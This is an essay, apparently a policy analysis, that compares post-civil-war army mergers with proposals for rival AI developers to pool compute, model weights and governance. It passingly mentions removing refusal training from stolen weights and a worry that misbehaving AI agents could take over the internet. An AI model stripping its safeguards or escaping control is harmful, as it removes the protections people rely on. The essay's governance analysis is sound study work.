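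If a merged army works as a symbol, it should make people elsewhere in the country more willing to share institutions. Yet nineteen years after Bosnia unified its army, Republika Srpska's assembly adopted a draft constitution that provided for a separate army. The symbol might work slowly, or Bosnia might have been more divided without the merged army. Most of Licklider's authors thought the army's symbolic role often mattered more than its strength, but Krebs objected that they relied on opinion rather than hard evidence.

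In Mozambique, the order of events counts against the claim that negotiating a merger builds trust. The negotiators settled the army's total size near the end, so that agreement could not have helped them settle most other points. Both sides then delayed demobilisation, and Dhlakama began to cooperate only after promises from the UN and donors. The officers planning the army may have come to trust one another, but their leaders still wanted outside guarantees.

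### Reasons to merge anyway

Licklider began his project expecting that merged armies would be hard to create but would make war less likely. He ended it believing that they were not hard to create and did not make war less likely. The eleven countries created merged armies after both victories and settlements, with foreign help ranging from almost none to a great deal. Instructors mostly used ordinary military training. The new armies were usually weaker than the old ones, but most committed far fewer human rights violations. Burundi's merged army even defeated the last of the rebels who had stayed outside it.

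According to Good Authority, countries can merge their forces successfully only if the warring factions want to. This seems to conflict with Licklider, who lists Bosnia and Congo as mergers that local leaders opposed. The two positions are compatible if success means more than creating the army, since Bosnia's merger stayed shallow and Congo's mixed brigades collapsed.

Licklider also found little or no violence during training, and thinks this was partly because the recruits had volunteered. Volunteering cannot be the whole explanation, because both sides in Mozambique also sent unwilling men. Former enemies can evidently train together, but they may still take sides when their old armies fight, as men in some of Zimbabwe's merged battalions did in February 1981.

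A stronger reply to Krebs and Licklider is that some wars might never end without the offer of a merger. In Burundi, talks with the last active rebel group, the National Liberation Forces, repeatedly stalled over the army. In July 2006 the group demanded 60 percent of the army's posts and the job of army chief before it would accept a permanent ceasefire, according to Mail & Guardian's *Peace talks* (2006).

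Comparing how long settlements last would miss this benefit. Suppose that 40 of 100 civil wars would end in a settlement if no merger were offered, and 50 would if one were. If 30 percent of settlements fail either way, peace lasts in 28 countries without the offer and 35 with it, even though settlements are no more durable. The failure rate with the offer would have to reach 44 percent to cancel the gain.

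Nobody knows how many wars are like this. The Burundian rebels' demand may have been an opening bid, and Nkomo signed the Lancaster House agreement without any promise about Zimbabwe's army. Licklider accepts that the future army is a critical issue in some wars, including Burundi's. He thinks outsiders can help when the local parties want a merger, but he opposes urging them to merge their forces.

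Licklider also suggests that merging armies might increase leaders' political will to keep the peace, in which case he and Krebs could not treat that will simply as a condition that existed beforehand. He cites Zirker, Danopoulos and Simpson, who argue that soldiers in developing countries can form an identity as strong as that of a separate ethnic group. Samii's finding that serving together reduced prejudice in Burundi's army fits this idea, but it concerned soldiers, not the politicians who decide on war. In Zimbabwe, the merger seems to have reduced political will, because each side hid troops, which made the other more suspicious.

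### A strong army in a weak state

Even if a merger helps end a war, the army it creates may later become a danger. Krebs and Licklider warn that where the security forces are strong and the rest of the state is weak, generals may interfere in politics or start military adventures abroad. Outsiders can build an army more easily than they can reform the police and courts, so their help tends to worsen this imbalance. Outsiders played a decisive part in five of the eleven mergers and a major part in three more. If the policy goes wrong, local people live with the results after the outsiders go home.

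Among the five main countries, Zimbabwe fits the warning best. Its army sent troops to Congo from 1998 to 2002, and officers and politicians smuggled diamonds out of the country. After the 2008 election, the opposition leader Morgan Tsvangirai became prime minister in a temporary unity government. Stapleton writes that the security chiefs at first refused to salute him. In 2017, the army settled the ruling party's succession by force.

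Mnangagwa, the president the army installed, has tried to limit its power. In February 2019 he retired or reassigned four generals who had planned the coup. But his vice-president, Chiwenga, who had led the coup, still had significant support among soldiers and war veterans in June 2026, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Mnangagwa vs Chiwenga* (2026). By then the two men were openly at odds, and the cabinet had drafted a constitutional change that would keep Mnangagwa in office until 2030 instead of 2028. The institute thought a confrontation could be close, although its account of the mood in the army relies partly on anonymous activists.

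It is less clear that the merger caused any of this. The takeover of the 1980s began when a civilian prime minister used part of the army against his coalition partner, and the officers gained political power later. By 2017 ZIPRA had long since lost its share of the army. An army of only ZANLA men might have been at least as loyal to the party. The merger did give ZANLA's commanders British training and control of a conventional army, which may have made them more powerful.

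None of the other four countries has had a coup since its merger. South Africa had a strong army but also a working state. The armies of Mozambique, Lebanon and Bosnia have had little ability or freedom to take power, though several Lebanese commanders have become president by agreement among politicians. The risk of a coup after a merger therefore seems real, but a coup is far from inevitable.

In 2013 Licklider wrote that he generally favoured measures that stop the killing quickly, including merged armies, even if they risked trouble later. Three years later he and Krebs concluded that pressing mergers on reluctant local forces was unwise and unethical. The disagreement is partly about whether a merger saves lives in the short term, which Licklider had come to doubt.

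### What counts as a stake in the army

Supporters of merging rival armies say it gives each side a stake in the force that could otherwise attack it. That stake can be salaries and posts, information about what the other side is planning, or the ability to stop the army from being used. The five mergers differed widely in how much of each they provided.

Salaries and posts are the easiest things to supply, and every merger provided some. In South Africa, the old army's soldiers kept their jobs, while about half of the registered guerrillas got jobs. Bosnia gives each community a third of the most senior posts. Lebanon's militias placed only a few thousand men, but the country's quotas reserve officers' posts for every large sect. Renamo got thousands of posts for soldiers at first and a few for generals later. ZIPRA started with about a third of Zimbabwe's officers. A salary gives a soldier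 something to lose from a new war, but so does any government job, and the government can take the salary away. ZIPRA's officers did not control the police who arrested their commanders, so their posts gave them little protection.

Information is more useful when the sides are unsure of each other's intentions. A party with officers at headquarters should be able to tell an ordinary exercise from preparations for an attack. Parties in Bosnia probably get the most information of this kind, because all three communities have officers in each of the main headquarters. Dodik may have been getting it from Serb generals, if the deputy defence minister's claim was true. In Lebanon, the main communities also have officers on the Military Council.

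MK's officers learned about the old South African army's plans by sitting on the planning committee before the election. After the election, the ANC had its own defence minister, so it no longer depended on the merger for this information. Renamo had a commander at the top of Mozambique's army only until 1995, though one of its generals became director of military information in 2018. In Zimbabwe, ZIPRA's deputy commander could follow what the ordinary army was doing, but 5 Brigade answered only to Mugabe. ZIPRA's Dabengwa knew the government was aware of the arms caches, but he still went to prison.

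The ability to block the army's use comes closest to solving the commitment problem, because it reduces what the stronger side can gain by breaking the agreement. In Bosnia, any member of the Presidency can stop the army from being used in an internal crisis. This veto has not been tested against a government determined to ignore it, and foreign troops have been in Bosnia throughout. In Lebanon, the protection is informal. Commanders have avoided orders that might split their mixed brigades, which has protected every large community from the army, including those with few militiamen in its ranks.

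In South Africa, the outgoing side had this protection when it mattered most, because its officers ran the army during the handover. The ANC gained control by winning the election, not through the former guerrillas' posts. Renamo could probably have obstructed the use of Mozambique's army while it shared the command, but it had lost that power long before government troops captured Dhlakama's base in 2013. ZIPRA never had this protection. It supplied half of the ordinary guerrillas in the new battalions, but Mugabe could send 5 Brigade instead.

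Zimbabwe and Mozambique are also the two countries where the government used troops against a former partner in the merger. This suggests that being able to block the army's use protects a partner better than holding a share of its jobs, though a government planning to attack its partner would also avoid giving it a veto. But an army that one side can block is hard to use when it is needed. The Lebanese government ordered its army to disarm Hezbollah, but the army has not done so by force, partly because of fears that it would split.

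## Could rival AI developers pool compute or capabilities?

Several American companies and some organisations in other countries are trying to build AI that outperforms people at almost every kind of mental work. Whoever succeeds first may gain power over the rest. A developer or country that is falling behind therefore resembles rebels about to disarm, because it may soon depend on promises it can't enforce. One possible answer is pooling, which means placing rivals' models, staff or compute (the specialised chips and data centres used to train and run AI models) under joint ownership or control. Each partner would get a share in the joint project and some power to block its misuse.

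Writers on AI have used the theory of commitment problems, but they don't seem to have compared AI projects with merged armies. The comparison is an analogy, so the history of Zimbabwe or Bosnia can suggest what might go wrong but can't predict it.

### Why a rival's lead creates a commitment problem

The closest treatment is *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), which draws on Fearon's and Powell's work and asks how the United States could reassure other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Patell and Guest are concerned with a "decisive strategic advantage", the ability to get one's way in every area of power and keep doing so indefinitely. They stress that AI may never provide this, but a government that expected the United States to gain such an advantage might attack before that happened.

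Promises of restraint are hard to believe here. A damaged reputation is a serious penalty today, but it might matter little to a country that no longer needed anyone's cooperation. Leaders may also be replaced, or change their minds once dominance is within reach. Sacrifices made to show good faith don't help much either, because an aggressive government would be willing to make the same ones. It would gain even more than a restrained government from being left alone until it was ready.

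Patell and Guest are more hopeful about cases where rivals are unsure whether such an advantage is possible, whether the United States will obtain it, or whether the United States would abuse it. Modest reassurance might then be enough to prevent rivals from attacking, and it might need to last only until they caught up.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that states would fight over AI. Policymakers may dismiss the danger as science fiction or be unable to destroy a rival's programme, and it is hard to imagine a state attacking a nuclear-armed rival over what looks like harmless research. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by contrast, argues that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, risks war unless rivals don't realise how important superintelligence is, don't know about the project or think they can still win.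 Rivals who think they can win have less reason to attack, but also less reason to pool their compute or capabilities.

Companies have less to fear from each other than states or rebels do, since the usual penalty for losing is lost business. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a problem in which each company does better by racing, whatever the others do, although all might prefer a slower pace. This differs slightly from the commitment problem in civil wars because it doesn't require a shift in power, but an enforceable agreement would solve either. Some of the companies' staff think much more than money is at stake. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that developers must coordinate to slow down in order "to survive".

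### What each proposal would pool

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting" that project. AGI usually means AI that can do most or all of the economically valuable work that people do. The details would depend on the case, but the typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

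The charter committed OpenAI to stop competing if it fell behind, but it did not bind the rival or promise OpenAI any share of the rival project or any vote in it. In civil war terms, this was an offer to demobilise without a merger. OpenAI could also easily avoid the commitment by deciding that the rival was not safety-conscious. The promise no longer seems to guide the company. Euronews (2026) reported that the new principles OpenAI published in April 2026 do not mention stepping aside. The old charter was still on OpenAI's website in June.

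CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, is a common model for a joint international AI laboratory. Its member governments jointly pay for equipment that most of them couldn't afford alone, and each has one vote in its council. Members can leave, as Spain did in 1969 before rejoining in 1983, but they can't take an accelerator with them. A country leaving a joint AI laboratory could much more easily take a copy of the laboratory's most valuable product, its trained AI systems.

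Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose a laboratory that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. The states that signed its treaty would support it together and share the benefits equitably. They would make cloud-computing companies block any outside training run above a set size, and they would restrict chip exports to countries that stayed out or broke the rules. A state that left would presumably face the same restrictions. *Taking control* (2023) pairs the consortium with a worldwide cap on compute so that the consortium would not have to race anyone. Hausenloy and colleagues say they do not address whether a ban on outside development of advanced AI is politically feasible.

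The most detailed terms are in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). It models the project on Intelsat, an international organisation set up to own a global satellite communications network. Forethought's earlier report, *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), favours this model over CERN and the Manhattan Project on the grounds that AGI's main uses will probably be commercial.

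The project would have nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The last four are included because chip manufacturing depends on them. The United States would own 52 percent, and the other eight founders would share 15 percent. Another 10 percent would go to countries that obeyed the limits on training AI, whether or not they joined. Other countries, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23 percent, but only countries could vote.

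Votes would follow ownership, so the United States could decide ordinary questions alone. For major decisions, such as which values to build into the AI and when to release it, Forethought's main proposal requires two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. The United States could block a major decision alone, because the others would have at most 48 percent of the votes. Any four of the nine founders could also block one together.

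Forethought's draft treaty leaves out the second condition, which could remove most of the other founders' protection. If companies and individuals bought the whole 23 percent, at most 77 percent of the shares would carry votes. The United States would own 52 of those 77, or 67.5 percent of the voting shares, just over two thirds. Unless the treaty fixed its votes at 52 percent, the United States could take major decisions alone, including amending the treaty. The other founders would still receive profits and information, but they would lose the power to block decisions, which was the kind of stake that protected partners best in the merged armies.

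The draft has no withdrawal clause. A country that left and trained large models without permission would lose access to AI-related trade. Leaving would therefore be expensive for a small country, but it might cost the United States much less, since half of the project's data centres would be on its territory.

Partners could also share control of chips and keep everything else separate. Patell and Guest discuss flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, which are mechanisms attached to AI chips that could stop the chips' owners from training models with certain dangerous abilities. They cite an estimate that the technology may take several more years to develop. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a "compute bank", a central stock of computing power that approved users could use remotely while the consortium monitored them.

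| | What partners would pool | Who would decide | What leaving would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2018 promise | OpenAI's help | Left to case-by-case agreements | Left to case-by-case agreements |
| A laboratory like CERN | Equipment and research | Member states, with one vote each | Loss of access to the laboratory |
| MAGIC | All advanced AI development | The states that sign its treaty | Probably restrictions on buying chips |
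| Intelsat for AGI | Development, data centres and profits | Countries, with votes based on ownership | Loss of AI trade for a country that trained large models without permission |
| Joint chip controls | Control over how chips are used | Whoever sets the controls | Depends on whether the controls stay active |

### Limits without a merger

In most of the cooperation under discussion in late 2026, developers would agree on rules but keep their own chips, staff and models rather than pool them. On 30 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved.

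They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that the score misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. The score measures a model before reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which the model learns to solve science problems and write code, among other things. A limit on the score would therefore encourage developers to put more effort into that stage.

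Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already set out a broader plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wants outside evaluators to work inside each company with access like an employee's. Companies in democracies would then agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would seek agreements with authoritarian governments. In November, he called in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) for legislation that would include limits on how fast AI improves itself. The White House has so far preferred a voluntary approach. In September, President Donald Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

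These plans resemble the arrangement in Bosnia's first ten years of peace, when each side kept its army under agreed restrictions. Limits avoid one of the main dangers of a merger, because no developer has to hand anything valuable to a rival and then hope for fair treatment. A developer that caught another cheating could start racing again with everything it had before. But limits don't give a developer a share in what its rivals build or a vote on how they use it.

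Pooling still requires limits on AI development. MAGIC and Forethought's project both depend on a ban on large training runs elsewhere, because a partner that could freely build the same thing at home would not be tied to the joint project. Doubts about whether agreed limits can be verified therefore apply to both proposals.

### Copies that leave and chips that stay

When a soldier deserts, the army loses that soldier, but a partner leaving a joint AI project could take a copy of the whole product while the project kept its own. An AI model's main component is its weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves, and they are stored as a computer file.

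This makes leaving more tempting than it was for Renamo or ZIPRA, but it also offers some protection. A partner with its own copy can't lose access to what the project has already built, so it would have something to fall back on if the deal failed, as the rebels in the opening section's example did with their posts in the merged army. The protection would fade as the project built better models, and it would be of little use to a partner without enough chips to run the copy.

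Giving each partner a copy of the model would protect the partners but create some risk for everyone else. Patell and Guest note that anyone who holds a model's weights can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests. A partner that left could remove these safeguards, and thieves could try to steal the weights from nine places instead of one.

Forethought therefore proposes to encrypt the weights and give each founding member a part. At least two thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them. This would stop a partner from leaving with the model and the United States from keeping it for itself. Forethought adds the condition "if technically feasible", and the difficulty is in using the model. A data centre normally needs decrypted weights to run it, so whoever controls the building may get a chance to copy them.

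Encryption also can't protect what researchers remember. Under MAGIC, scientists would sign non-disclosure agreements backed by the threat of prison, and they could not work on similar projects after leaving. Those rules might bind a scientist who changed jobs, but they would be much harder to enforce if the scientist's own government had left the consortium and wanted to hire people who had worked there.

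Chips are more like tanks, because they are physical objects in known places and only one partner can use a chip at a time. Hausenloy and colleagues call compute easily detectable and quote an estimate by the researcher Lennart Heim that perhaps 30 organisations worldwide had enough to train the most advanced models in 2023. Partners could count large data centres and divide them between countries more easily than they could share control of a file.

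But dividing the data centres would leave each host with a force of its own, much like Bosnia's separate battalions. The United States would have half of the project's compute on its soil and could try to take it over. To guard against this, Forethought proposes kill switches that the leaders of all the founding members could use. These are the nearest equivalent to a veto over the army, because they would make the data centres less valuable to a partner that seized them.

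If any founder could use a kill switch alone, each of the nine governments could stop the project, whether to prevent a seizure, to bargain for something else or by mistake. If several had to agree, the host might have time to copy the weights to other chips. The host would also have engineers and police at the site, who might disable the switch first. A kill switch is therefore likely to work better against a slow takeover than a sudden one.

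Counting chips may also become less useful, because better methods let developers train an equally capable model with less compute. Hausenloy and colleagues would lower their threshold over time to allow for this. Part of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from such gains. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a member of the evaluation group METR who considers perplexity a much better basis for limits than compute because of these gains.

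### Projects outside the merger

In Zimbabwe, Mugabe made ZIPRA's share of the army almost worthless by building 5 Brigade outside it. A partner in a joint AI project could do the same by running a separate project of its own. Patell and Guest explain that the other partners would struggle to rule this out, because they would have to confirm that the AI systems they knew about were harmless and that no others existed. The second check might require intrusive nationwide tracking of compute.

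*The Manhattan Trap* argues that a race to superintelligence probably could not be kept secret, because the work is so large. Hausenloy and colleagues, who want the laboratory they propose to keep secrets, note that the United States concealed the nature of the Manhattan Project from 1942 to 1946, although 130,000 people worked on it at its peak. Both could be right, because a rival might see an enormous data centre without knowing what it was for. A developer with many ordinary customers could perhaps hide a forbidden training run among its legitimate work.

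A partner might not need to keep a separate programme secret. Mugabe announced his brigade publicly, and ZIPRA could do nothing about it. The AI equivalent would be a military programme that a government openly excluded from the joint project on grounds of national security. Inspectors could report such a programme, but the other partners would need some way to make the government stop. Forethought's project would let them use the kill switches or threaten to withhold chips or the machines that make them. That threat is why it matters that the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany would be founders.

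### Whether a merger could keep up

A merger works only if the balance of power doesn't shift too far before it is complete. Sudan's generals went to war over whether a merger should take two years or ten, and even Zimbabwe's hurried merger took about a year and a half. AI may change the balance faster than that. Amodei writes that progress has been "drastically faster" since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build its successors. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a group of misbehaving AI agents could be able to take over the whole internet. In one of Forethought's scenarios, American political leaders believe that AI methods could become 100,000 times more efficient within a year, though Forethought thinks these leaders are more likely to expect AI to matter only about as much as electricity or the internet.

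Even the numbers in the proposals date quickly. In 2023 Hausenloy and colleagues suggested banning outside training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations. Forethought's treaty of January 2026 would require permission above 10²⁷, a thousand times as many. The two thresholds have somewhat different purposes, but negotiators who spent two years on a treaty could easily find its central threshold out of date.

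A leading AI developer could try to compensate the others with profits or access to its models as it pulled ahead, like the government in the opening section's example that pays off rebels as they slowly weaken. If the developer's lead suddenly became decisive, the others would have to trust it to keep compensating them.

Starting the merger might also hurt the leader, because a partner could learn its methods and then leave. Anthropic's behaviour suggests that developers take this risk seriously. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company gave evaluators extensive access but then removed from the published report most of the evidence they had found most informative. It said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also acknowledged that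 publishing the company's perplexity scores would give competitors a clearer picture of its position. Partners in a joint laboratory would have to share far more than either company did.

Partners could reduce this danger by pooling new compute first and sharing methods later, once each has contributed something it would lose by leaving. They might also find it easier to agree before anyone knows who will lead, because all of them would then see a guaranteed share as insurance. This is one reason to work out the terms now. Forethought expects that a sudden change in political opinion could make governments want a project quickly, and that they would benefit from having a good design ready.

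### Companies have a superior and states do not

Unlike rebels and governments, two companies that set up a joint project can sign a contract and go to court if one of them breaks it. Companies within one country may therefore not need joint ownership to solve their commitment problem. A law that limited them all, enforced by inspectors and fines, could solve it more simply.

Their government can also take what they build. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* notes that a government that sees a company becoming extremely powerful can take control of it, or threaten to. This protects the public from the company but gives foreign countries a reason to fear the company. When Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the best human players at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American power, according to a study that Patell and Guest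 quote. A merger of American companies would not reassure them and might look like a national project.

States resemble the parties to a civil war because no court stands above them. Walter's remedy for civil wars was an outside protector, but it is hard to think of anyone who could protect China and the United States from each other. Unlike rebels, however, states keep their armies when they make peace, and some also keep nuclear weapons. Joining an AI project would not disarm them unless AI became powerful enough to overcome those defences. Whether a joint project would face a commitment problem as severe as that of a civil war depends on whether AI could become that powerful.

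The states that most need reassurance might not join. Forethought leaves China out of the founding members because it presumes the United States would refuse, though China could buy a share later. Britain and Canada would gain some influence over American AI, but neither was ever very likely to come into conflict with the United States. An AI project that excluded the main rival, or offered it only a minor share, would treat that rival as Lebanon treated the Lebanese Forces, though the rival would be far stronger than they were.

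### Objections to pooling

Pooling could concentrate power, the danger it is supposed to prevent. Altman and Brockman argue in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that commercial competition helps prevent such a concentration. A successful joint project would remove much of that competition. *The Manhattan Trap* warns that superintelligence would also give its controllers unprecedented power at home, which would be hard to reconcile with democratic checks and balances.

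Forethought replies that a coalition of democracies is less likely to become authoritarian than a single country, because each partner fears the others and will insist on safeguards. This is a good reason to prefer a joint project to one run by the United States alone, but those safeguards would give less protection to countries outside the coalition. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* points out that other states could threaten a single leading country with war or a chip embargo to get access to its model. They could not do this so easily to a consortium that contained most of the strong states and the whole chip supply chain. Forethought's project would promise non-members profits and respect for their sovereignty, but non-members would have little power to enforce those promises, so the commitment problem would remain for them.

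A pool run by companies raises a similar objection. Karpf, a critic of the technology industry, doubts that the industry should police itself at all. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Amodei called for a slowdown while Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leading company gains from rules that keep every company in its current position. The rules may still be good, but this is a reason for someone other than the leader to write them.

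Competition law is a more immediate obstacle. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of an American antitrust investigation may deter developers from running joint safety tests, sharing information and pooling resources, even where these would clearly help. According to an article in Lawfare, the problem is most acute for a coordinated pause, since competitors would be agreeing to hold back their most profitable products.

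OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had nevertheless been working together on safety for several weeks by mid-September 2026. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that the companies' worries about antitrust made many people suspect ulterior motives.

Another article in Lawfare suggests that Congress could protect safety cooperation by law, as it already does for companies that share information about cyberattacks. Regulators could also announce that they would weigh the benefits of honest safety research instead of treating it as automatically illegal. Full pooling would be harder to excuse than a joint safety test, because it would combine the products the companies compete on. It would probably need its own law or treaty, and the governments that wrote it would want a large say in the project.

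Pooling could make AI models more or less secure. Forethought expects more government involvement to protect models better than private companies do, but warns that more partners would make secrets harder to keep. Hausenloy and colleagues would isolate their proposed laboratory from the internet, watch its staff closely and let each scientist see only part of the work. Those precautions conflict with the purpose of a merger, which is to let each side see what the others are doing. If a government's scientists could see only their own part, it would have to trust whoever could see the rest.

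A single project could also be worse at research. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that several groups with different approaches would probably make AI safe faster than one. They suggest a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each free to choose its own scientific direction, and accept that this would make security and control harder. Such a network would also raise the same choice as merging armies, between mixed units and separate ones. A laboratory with its own staff, chips and leaders could do original work, but it could also carry on alone immediately if its government left the consortium.
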